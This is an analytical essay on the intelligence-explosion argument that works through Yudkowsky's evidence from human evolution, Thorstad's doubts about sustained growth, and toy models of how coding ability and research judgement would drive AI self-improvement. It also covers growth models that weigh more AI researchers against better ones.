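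Chalmers weakens the requirement so that G need only track the ability to create systems with H, not H itself. For example, a brilliant designer of minds may be no happier than anyone else but might be able to design happy ones. Like the idea of an AI researcher that builds an AI biologist, this works only if design ability helps with every kind of mind.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't be enough, because the argument needs H to keep rising at levels of G that nobody has observed. Suppose the true relation were

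H = 2G / (G + 1)

When G is 1, H is 1. When G doubles to 2, H rises to 1.33, and anyone studying systems in that range would find that more G always comes with more H. But at G = 100, H is only 1.98, and it never reaches 2, so G could explode without H doubling. To rule this out, we would need to understand why G raises H, because we can't tell from a correlation among existing systems where the curve bends.

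### Evidence from human evolution

The most detailed attempt to find evidence for large returns is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky calls the central quantity *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. A system puts mental effort into making larger, faster or better-designed minds, and the return is how much more mental effort those minds then supply.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, one neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k stays below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed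 of growth depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as on how large they are, which is why he expects an AI to rewrite its software before it tries to build chip factories.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium, but k is a handy way to compare the columns in the table. In the 10% column each gain is 1.1 times as large as the last (0.1, then 0.11, then 0.121), so k is 1.1. In the halving column it is about a half. Yudkowsky thinks that a self-improving AI would have a k well above 1, and he argues for this from the history of human brains:

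- *Time.* If each improvement had been much harder than the last, later steps should have taken far longer. But evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky admits that these steps may not be equal in size, so he also points to brain volumes, tools and campfires, which seem to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.
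- *Size.* Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Whatever separates us from chimpanzees, it didn't take a hundred times the hardware.
- *Energy.* The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, evolution could have used better neural "algorithms" to do the same thinking with a smaller, cheaper brain. Brains grew, so extra thinking must still have paid.

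One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, so that the same progress took far more selection pressure. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that gives its bearer a fitness advantage of s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations to do so in a population of N. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, this gives a 6% chance and about 875 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had become tiny, most would have disappeared, and brains would hardly have evolved.

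This is a decent argument against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. However, it measures benefits in surviving offspring, which can differ from benefits in thinking. For example, Yudkowsky mentions that everyone might prefer the cleverest mates, so that being slightly cleverer would lead to disproportionately more offspring.

The evidence doesn't support carry-over, because evolution was the designer throughout. As Yudkowsky says, it didn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan further changes to DNA. He gets from evolution to an intelligence explosion by "folding in" the curve, keeping the difficulty of each improvement the same but having the improving mind supply the effort. That step works only if a smarter mind is better at designing minds. The best support for this in his paper is that human brains, which he thinks evolved mostly to model and outwit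 other humans, could also invent computer science. This is a single case of ability carrying over into research, and nobody has yet seen a second round.

A further objection is that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely through language, which lets knowledge build up over generations, and that a species can cross that threshold only once. This raises the possibility of diminishing returns, since the biggest improvements may already be behind us. Yudkowsky replies that every improvement is in some sense a one-time gain, as nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He sees no particular reason for improvements to run out at the human level.

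He also thinks an intelligence explosion could start with a machine far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. An AI might start one by being very good at computer science, even if it were poor at charming people. He guesses, mostly from ignorance, that the threshold lies well above an improved compiler and significantly below a fast machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann. This fits Chalmers's restatement well, because G could then be quite a narrow ability.

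### Doubts about sustained growth

David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is coherent. He objects to how much growth an explosion requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Faster growth often doesn't last. For example, a famous model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

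He gives five reasons for doubt:

- *Burden of proof.* The claim is extraordinary, so a few suggestive considerations aren't enough.
- *Ideas get harder to find.* The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.
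- *Bottlenecks.* If a process can speed up nine-tenths of its work but not the rest, it can never become more than ten times as fast.
- *Physical limits.* Transistors are already close to the size of atoms, and chips overheat.
- *Weak returns on hardware.* Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction has grown at best linearly.

All five of these could be right even if every gain in intelligence brought an equal gain in design ability, so none of them is an objection to carry-over. Harder ideas and weak returns on hardware are forms of diminishing returns, and the bottlenecks and physical limits are separate constraints on growth.

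The drug and chip figures are good evidence that returns diminish, but they don't show whether AI research would slow down. That depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than researchers get better, and the estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite for AI software is compatible with either answer. The hardware argument is weaker than it looks for chess and Go. In the Elo ratings used for both games, every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether returns on hardware look poor depends partly on whether you measure performance by Elo or by odds.

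Thorstad has also softened his conclusion. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the later manuscript. "Undersupported" suits his arguments better, because most of them show that the case for an explosion is incomplete.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers includes an objection to carry-over. Chalmers supports proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He says the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person is relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In the part of his reply about diminishing returns, Thorstad says this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that growth would continue through many rounds.

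Thorstad also points out that Chalmers's example is about design capacity, whereas the thesis is about intelligence. In his view, plenty of people alive at the time surpassed Turing in intelligence but came nowhere near him as designers of thinking machines. If so, greater intelligence did not bring greater design capacity in Chalmers's own example.

Chalmers could drop the notion of intelligence and let G be design capacity, as his restatement allows. But then the example works only if Turing's machines were good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. Someone with a great deal of G built machines with a great deal of one kind of H, the ability to calculate, but almost no G.

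## What follows if AI research needs several separate abilities

Chalmers's capacity G could be as narrow as programming ability, but AI research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what surprising results mean. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts the automation of AI research, tracks two skills for this reason: coding, which makes experiments quicker to set up, and *research taste*, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

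Combining these abilities into one limits what a forecast can cover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which treats taste and software engineering as one skill. Its author therefore uses the model to predict when AI research will be automated, but not how fast progress would go afterwards.

Two small models illustrate how needing several separate abilities could affect the self-improvement loop. Their numbers are invented, so the results are not forecasts. Both models leave out diminishing returns, so a given amount of research produces the same gain in the hundredth round as in the first. They also hold compute and human help fixed. Any slowdown in growth in these models therefore comes from imperfect carry-over.

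### Two abilities that grow like one

Let c be a system's skill at coding and j its judgement about research. Each round changes them as follows:

gain in c = 0.1c + 0.4j

gain in j = 0.1c + 0.1j

Good judgement helps the next system's coding a lot, perhaps by picking better training methods, and each ability also helps in smaller ways. If both start at 1, the next system has 1.5 of coding and 1.2 of judgement, and the one after that has 2.13 and 1.47. Coding grows by 50% and then 42%, judgement by 20% and then 23%. Neither rate is steady, but the weighted sum c + 2j behaves differently:

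gain in (c + 2j) = (0.1c + 0.4j) + 2 × (0.1c + 0.1j) = 0.3c + 0.6j = 0.3 × (c + 2j)

The weighted sum grows by exactly 30% every round, whatever mixture of abilities the first system has. For example, a pure coder with c = 4 and j = 0 and a pure judge with c = 0 and j = 2 both have a weighted sum of 4. The coder's successor has c = 4.4 and j = 0.4, and the judge's successor has c = 0.8 and j = 2.2, so both successors have a weighted sum of 5.2.

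So c + 2j is self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense, although no single ability underlies it. A mixture can therefore supply the variable for Bostrom's rate equation, which weakens Fodor's dilemma in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, where a mixture of many abilities leaves Bostrom without one. Each ability's contribution to the next round determines its weight, so the weights aren't a matter of taste, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel worried they would be in scoring general intelligence. If you add c and j with equal weights, the score rises by 20% for the coder and 50% for the judge. Among positive weights, only the ratio of one to two gives every system the same steady rate.

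Most of the growth comes from the links between the abilities. Without the links, so that coding only improves coding and judgement only improves judgement, each grows by 10% a round. Now do the opposite and let each ability improve only the other:

gain in c = 0.4j

gain in j = 0.1c

The sum c + 2j still grows by 20% a round, even though neither ability directly improves itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar result for organizations. Progress across several laboratories can reinforce itself even when no single laboratory's progress would, because an advance at one improves the tools that another uses. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that research sectors can reinforce each other enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Several abilities can therefore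 rise together, as the commenters told Fodor they might.

However, the steady 30% depends on gains that add up in fixed proportions, and on scales for coding and judgement that make "0.4j" meaningful. The model also implies, oddly, that a pure coder with no judgement improves as fast as anyone.

### When a surplus can't cover a shortage

In the first model, two units of coding can always replace one unit of judgement, which makes them what economists call *substitutes*. That seems wrong for research, at least at the extremes. A tireless programmer who can't tell a good experiment from a bad one will mostly write good code for bad experiments. If coding and judgement depend on each other, they are *complements*, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

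The second model therefore makes research output, R, the harmonic mean of the two abilities:

R = 2cj / (c + j)

This is the rule for average speed on a return journey. If you drive to a town at 30 miles an hour and come back at 60, you average 40. However fast you come back, you can't average 60, because the drive out has already taken as long as the whole journey would at that speed.

Both abilities start at 1, and every round adds a fixed share of R to each. The table shows research output for three ways of dividing the gains. The last column gives coding ability when coding receives all the gains.

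| Rounds | R, gains split 50/50 | R, 90% to coding | R, all to coding | Coding, all to coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 1.54 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.18 | 1.66 | 4.87 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 3.14 | 1.78 | 8.27 |
| 10 | 57.67 | 7.31 | 1.89 | 17.46 |

If the gains are split evenly between coding and judgement, R grows by 50% every round. If they all go to coding, R grows by 33%, then 15%, then 8%. Coding rises without limit, but R never reaches 2. If judgement gets a tenth of the gains, R's growth starts at 39%, falls to 28% and then 23%, and settles at 18%. A small share for judgement is therefore enough to keep R growing, though much more slowly than with an even split. If coding's share is s, the abilities end up in the ratio s to 1 − s, and R's long-run growth rate is 2s(1 − s).

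Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the same stall in an algorithm with two necessary parts. If the computing costs of the parts add up, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

which is the harmonic mean apart from a factor of two. If AI speeds up only the second part, progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the first part as well. They suggest that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. If so, gains in real AI research could be quite lopsided. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same pattern in a different pair of quantities, where the slower one sets the pace and neither can replace the other.

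The harm from a lopsided loop depends on how well one ability can substitute for the other. Suppose again that coding gets all the gains, but R is calculated differently. With the ordinary average, (c + j)/2, research grows by 50% every round, however the gains are split. With the geometric mean, √(cj), growth falls from 41% to 31% to 24% and keeps falling, but R still increases without limit. Of the three formulas, only the harmonic mean puts a ceiling on R. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is infinite for the ordinary average, 1 for the geometric mean and one half for the harmonic mean. Any value below 1 gives a ceiling when one ability stays fixed.

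That elasticity would be hard to estimate for coding and judgement. It is still unclear even for compute and research staff, which a firm can at least count. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In an alternative that allows for the growing demands of frontier experiments, the same data make them strong complements, with an elasticity near zero. So choosing between the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the second model is mostly a guess for now.

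### What the scores would show

After one round, R is 1.33 in the loop that gives judgement none of the gains, 1.39 in the loop that gives it a tenth, and 1.50 in the loop that splits them evenly. A benchmark could easily miss the difference between the first two, yet the loop that gives judgement a tenth will grow forever, while the one that gives it nothing will never double. Someone who saw only the first round would have little idea which of the three loops they were watching.

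Test scores could make a stall harder to notice. In the loop that stalls, coding ability rises more than seventeenfold in ten rounds, and its gain grows every round, from 1.00 in the first to 1.88 in the tenth. A chart of coding scores would curve slightly upwards, and someone might mistake it for the start of an explosion. Averaging coding with judgement wouldn't fix this, because the average also rises from 1 to 9.2 while research output less than doubles.

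Here the third link in the chain holds, because each system improves on its maker, but the fourth fails, because the improvement is in an ability that research already has plenty of. After ten rounds, a small gain in judgement would raise R about 300 times as much as the same gain in coding. So it is useful to ask whether a real round of self-improvement raised the ability in shortest supply.

Burtsev makes a related argument, with other causes in mind, that rapid benchmark gains are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Plenty of compute or human effort can produce fast progress without such a loop, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may be too slow to notice. He concludes that we need to estimate the feedback over several development cycles.

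The second model also describes a laboratory where AI writes the code and people supply the judgement. If the people get no better, AI coders can at most double the laboratory's research output from the starting point in the table. Cunningham and colleagues include this bottleneck, noting that human labour could run short if AI agents can't help with some parts of research, for example because they lack taste. The AI Futures Project also expects further gains in coding to matter less and less, but in its model this is because fast coders run out of compute for experiments. Taste then becomes more valuable because it gets more out of each experiment.

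Better taste alone might then make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last, which the project calls a *taste-only singularity*. This depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If taste, the scarce ability, can improve itself this way, progress can accelerate even when there is more coding ability than research can use.

### A shortage that moves

The split of gains between abilities can change from round to round. If all the gains go to coding in one round, all to judgement in the next, and so on, R grows by 33%, 62%, 39% and 56% in the first four rounds. After six rounds it reaches 10.2, compared with 11.4 if the gains are split evenly every round. Lopsided rounds therefore do almost no harm if the favoured ability alternates, and a single round of slow or fast growth is weak evidence about carry-over.

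Research surely needs more than two abilities, and fixing a shortage of one exposes a shortage of another. The risk is that the shortage moves to an ability that the loop can't improve. How far research output can rise then depends on how many abilities get stuck. If R is the harmonic mean of n abilities that all start at 1, and k of them never improve, R can approach but not pass n/k. One stuck ability out of twenty still allows almost a twentyfold rise in research output, which would be an enormous change even without an endless explosion. With ten out of twenty stuck, the ceiling is 2, the same as with one out of two.

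Economists who model whole economies disagree about how much such ceilings matter. Jones argues that economic growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. These results can both be right, because the effect of a weak link depends on how long it stays weak. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that automation in the United States has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Judgement in AI research might likewise start to improve at a machine's pace once AI can do some of it.

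### Working on the weakest ability

The pessimistic case assumes that research keeps improving coding ability long after further gains have stopped being useful. A sensible developer would notice and work on judgement instead, and so might a capable AI system. This is the best reply to the second model. It resembles Bostrom's suggestion, summarized in *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, that an AI with strong AI research skills might use them to build the social skills it lacks.

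Judgement is a harder case than social skills, because AI research itself depends on it. A system that is poor at research has to use that poor research to improve. In the model, even poor research is enough to raise judgement. After ten rounds, the stalled loop has coding at 17.46, judgement at 1 and R at 1.89. If it then puts everything into judgement, R rises to 4.96 in the next round, then 10.8, then 18.1. A loop that had split its gains evenly from the start would have reached 18.1 in just over seven rounds, so neglecting judgement delays the loop by about six rounds. It does no lasting damage, because the unused coding ability becomes useful as judgement improves. Coding scores would not change during those three rounds, even though they are the loop's best.

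Targeting can turn a stall into growth, but it has limits. If judgement starts at zero, R is zero and the system can't begin, so people would have to supply the judgement. Growth may also be very slow, because judgement may be harder to improve than coding. Suppose a unit of research improves judgement only a ninth as much as it improves coding. The best policy is then to devote three quarters of all research to judgement, and growth settles at 12.5% a round instead of 50%. If a unit of research improves judgement only a hundredth as much, the best rate is about 1.7%.

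There is encouraging early evidence that models can be trained in research judgement at a reasonable price. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, which trains models on signals of what the research community valued. The resulting judge of research ideas beat strong language models on the project's own benchmark, and what it learned carried over to papers from later years and to fields it hadn't seen. A second model, trained to propose ideas, produced ones rated higher in potential impact than the baselines' ideas. But highly rated ideas may still fail when tested, and the community's preferences may be a poor guide to which idea will improve the next AI system.

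Ordinary prompting seems to do much less. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), leading models given criteria for judging research scored near chance and leaned towards favourable verdicts. The proposed remedy is also training, on the records that institutions leave behind. Both remedies use judgements that people have already made. Those may be enough to bring a system to the level of good human researchers, but it is less clear what would replace them beyond that level.

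Targeting a weakness also requires a way to find it. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) describes a procedure that identifies the skills a model lacked on each test question and looks up training examples for each missing skill. The model is then trained either on those examples or on new questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes based on them. This procedure suits skills that have test questions and a stock of examples. Choosing a research direction has few of either, and the results of a choice can take months to come in.

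A weak system may also be bad at repairing itself. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) tested this on "skills", which are instructions people had written for AI agents, using ones that weaker models struggled to follow. Four strong models rewrote the instructions using a guide based on an analysis of earlier failures. All four raised the weak models' average score, the best two by about 0.09. When the weak models rewrote their own instructions with the same guide, they scored lower than with the originals.

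This is a problem for the targeting reply, because the systems that most needed the repair couldn't make it. But the test was narrow, since each model had only one attempt at each skill, worked without records of its previous runs, and changed instructions rather than a model's weights. A system that could study its own failures and try several repairs might do better. The strong models' success also suggests that when several systems work together, one system's judgement can make up for another's lack of it.

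## Getting more AI researchers compared with getting better ones

A laboratory that can't make its AI researcher better could still make it cheaper to run, and then run more copies. Most recent growth models of self-improvement describe these gains, tracking how much AI labour a stock of chips can supply rather than how intelligent each AI worker is. The carry-over assumption is much easier to satisfy when the next round needs only more of the same workers, but the outcome may not be the explosion that Good described.

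### Speed, numbers and intelligence

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Within four years, speed passes every finite level, although no researcher has become more intelligent. Chalmers doesn't count added speed alone as added intelligence, and he calls the two explosions "logically independent". Solomonoff also considered a rapid rise in the number of AI researchers, which Chalmers calls a population explosion.

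Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual world of software minds whose computing power keeps growing. What happens depends on how the world uses the extra power:

- If everything speeds up together, minds and surroundings alike, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down.
- If only one mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation and should decide better. There may be a limit to how much it can do with the information it has.
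- If the power goes into adding inhabitants, each mind still has a fixed amount of computing power, so its intelligence stays bounded even with better algorithms. The society may invent things faster, and it might count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

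*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes an objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who argues that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

The dog is a poor comparison for a system that is already competent. A chess program with more time searches further ahead and usually plays better. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms improve with more computing power, though on realistic learning problems they tend to stop improving before they reach the best answer. He concludes that it is hard to separate speed from intelligence clearly. Extra speed and extra workers produce better work on some problems and not on others, so anyone building a growth model has to assume how far they can substitute for better researchers.

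### The equation behind the growth models

The usual rate of exchange comes from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many make less than twice the progress. The positive number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones explained past exponential growth by pointing out that the population had grown too.

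In AI research, better technology can itself increase the number of researchers. Ord sets out the step that closes the loop. Take an AI that does research as well as a person, let A be its computational efficiency, and let C be the compute available to run it. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 93% as long as the one before, and an infinite series of doublings takes only about 15 times as long as the first. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so progress slows. The ratio λ/β, which is the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input, is 1.2 in the first case and about 0.86 in the second.

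Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, use a model of this type. They argue that AI systems able to do all of AI research could set off a runaway loop even without more chips. They base this on the rate at which past research effort has improved algorithms, which suggests to them that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli puts their range at 1 to 4 doublings of output per doubling of input, and lists central estimates from other work of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

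Most of these figures are above the threshold of 1, but they aren't independent. Davidson and Houlden (2025) write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates. The evidence is also mostly about efficiency, such as how much less compute a program needs to reach a given standard. Davidson and Houlden adjust for other kinds of progress, but their result is a single number for the returns, 1.2, which doesn't distinguish between research that produced more workers and research that produced better ones.

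### An explosion of labour

Ord points out that when A is efficiency, the equation describes an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. A laboratory that went through one would have an enormous number of researchers, each about as capable as those it started with. Davidson and colleagues similarly liken extra compute for running AI to a larger pool of researchers.

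When self-improvement works by adding more AI researchers, gains carry over almost automatically from one round to the next. Each round makes AI researchers cheaper to run, so the next round can have the additional researchers it needs. No one needs to show that an AI that is better at chemistry is also better at designing AI, or that a better designer will produce a successor that is better still.

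The loop still depends on two conditions. First, the AI must be able to do all of AI research before the loop begins, which assumes the link between general capability and research ability. Second, the cheaper version must be as good a researcher as the one it replaces. If a compressed model gets the same test scores as the original but chooses worse experiments, the laboratory may produce less research even with more workers.

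Ord treats the labour explosion as "something of a lower bound" on what might happen, because at every point the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably include some of both. This reasoning is sound if the efficiency model is right, since an extra option can't make the best available plan worse. The bound doesn't apply to a laboratory whose AI can do only part of the research. It also doesn't show how intelligent the machines would become, and Ord says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done.

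He also doubts that unlimited efficiency would bring every ability. Much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited compute, so a system could become infinitely efficient and still be worse than people at some intellectual work.

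The length of each round also limits the speed of improvement. Solomonoff's series depends on the rounds becoming shorter, from two years to one and then to six months. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shrink it that far. Suppose that training a successor always takes at least a month, and that each successor is 10% better. However many researchers the laboratory has, its AI then improves at most about threefold a year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

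### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The L in Jones's standard equation counts researchers in units of productivity, so Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, might count as a hundred first-year computer science students. The equation therefore implies that enough of those students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli objects that this is implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much stronger one.

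He therefore divides research into tasks and measures progress on two margins:

- *Efficiency* is research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do.
- The *automated share* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do at all. Tadepalli calls it capability.

The tasks in AI research are complements, so adding more students or more copies of a weak AI helps only with the tasks they can do, and people have to do the rest.

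A small case shows how the margins interact. Take a laboratory with 100 people, and let the elasticity of substitution between tasks be one half, as it was for the harmonic mean of coding and judgement. Write a for the automated share, X for AI labour (in researcher-equivalents) and L for the number of people. When the laboratory divides its labour in the best way, Tadepalli's formula for research output reduces to

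R = 1 / (a²/X + (1−a)²/L)

This holds until a reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, there isn't enough AI labour for all the tasks AI could do, so people go back to doing some of them, and R equals L + X.

| AI labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

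With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour only quadruples the laboratory's output, from 100 to 400. The people can all move to the half that AI can't do, which doubles the effort on each of those tasks. After that, cheaper AI adds nothing more. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slow tasks increasingly limit overall progress as the others become very productive.

Automation without efficiency gains fails for a different reason. With 100 researchers' worth of AI labour, raising the automated share from 50% to 99% adds nothing, because the laboratory has to spread the same labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among the automated researchers, and a fixed population can't sustain growth when ideas get harder to find.

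To turn this into a condition for an explosion, he makes both margins depend on a technology level, A. Efficiency grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). With σ for the elasticity of substitution, the two returns are

efficiency returns = λη / β

automated-share returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

When cumulative research doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and automated-share returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table's bottom row doubles. For example, going from 50% to 75% automated would raise the ceiling from 400 to 1,600, which is two doublings. If the laboratory's cumulative research had doubled in the meantime, the automated-share returns would be 2.

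With chips and people fixed, AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if both returns exceed one. Each doubling of research then produces more than enough progress for the next. In the long run the smaller return determines the pace, so a very high return on one can't make up for a return below one on the other.

### What recent data imply

Efficiency is the simpler margin to estimate. In Tadepalli's baseline, the efficiency of AI on a fixed task grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff at leading laboratories by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the first continuous growth rate (0.92) by the second (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

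There is no public list of the AI research tasks that AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He credits 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which wouldn't grow in a purely software-driven explosion.

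| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Automated-share returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

The intervals come from 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both returns exceed one in 49% of the simulations. In 37%, only the return for the automated share exceeds one, in 7% only the return for efficiency does, and in the remaining 7% neither does.

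Tadepalli's 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the data on past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model were exactly right. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, returns measured over a limited stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

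Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. This finding depends only on which margin is slower, not on whether either has returns above one. Still, the efficiency figure pools four sources that disagree widely. The growth rate behind it is 1.17 a year in a study of the falling price of running AI models, and 0.09 in a study of algorithmic gains that don't depend on a model's scale. Used alone, the price study would give returns of about 1.4, and the other about 0.1. Knowing the true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation ends in an explosion.

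The figure of 3.45 for the automated-share returns depends on two uncertain inputs. The first is the estimate of how much work lies in long tasks, which uses only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours and none that took longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour cuts the returns to about 1.4. The second is how easily one research task can substitute for another. No direct estimate of this exists, so Tadepalli borrows an elasticity of 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. Assuming no substitution at all would by itself cut the returns to about 1.35. With both changes they would be about 0.5, and the automated share would be the bottleneck.

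### Where the model still assumes carry-over

Separating the number of researchers from their quality deals with the worst feature of the standard equation, that enough weak researchers can do everything. But Tadepalli still has to connect one round to the next, and several of his choices guarantee that the gains are of a useful kind.

The most important assumption is the single technology level. Research raises A, which raises efficiency and the automated share together in fixed proportions. A real round can be more lopsided. Faster code for running a model, for example, lets it do every automated task with less compute but doesn't automate any new tasks. In the table, a laboratory with half its tasks automated and 1,000 researchers' worth of AI labour would gain only 9% in research output from a tenfold rise in efficiency. A run of such rounds would look like rapid progress in efficiency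 but would barely help the next round. Tadepalli's equations can't represent this pattern because η and μ are constants. He acknowledges that this limitation matters most for the automated share.

His data show that both margins have been improving, which is better evidence than a definition. But people did most of the research over that period, which is why he counts the research input as human labour, so the data show the mixture of gains that human research produced. The model assumes that AI researchers would produce the same mixture, much as Yudkowsky kept evolution's difficulty curve but let the improving mind supply the effort. If AI does best at work whose results are easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, a larger share of its gains could be in efficiency.

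Ranking tasks by length also rules out the possibility that AI's progress on one ability stalls. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to choose between three experiments and a week to move a large program to a new computer system, so in the model AI takes over the choice long before it can move the program. The model assumes that AI can make any judgement people make quickly once its time horizon is long enough. This assumption looks particularly risky because METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and choosing a research direction usually has neither.

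If quick but difficult judgements make up 5% of research and AI never learns to make them, output can still rise 400-fold at the elasticity used in the table. If they make up 30%, output can rise only 11-fold. Neither case meets Tadepalli's condition for an explosion.

Tadepalli set out to avoid trading quality for quantity, but his approach still allows that trade within each task. He treats an AI that does a task superbly as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost, and counts both as efficient. So enough adequate choices of research direction are worth as much as one excellent choice. He acknowledges that the Radford problem remains here, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

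For some tasks, having more AI researchers is a reasonable substitute for having better ones. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of writing a much faster version of some program, and a test can identify the faster versions. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one much faster version is 87%. Without a test, the laboratory would have to pick one of the hundred at random, and its chance of picking a much faster version would still be 2%. Research taste has far fewer tests than debugging does, so it is the ability for which more workers are the poorest substitute for better ones.

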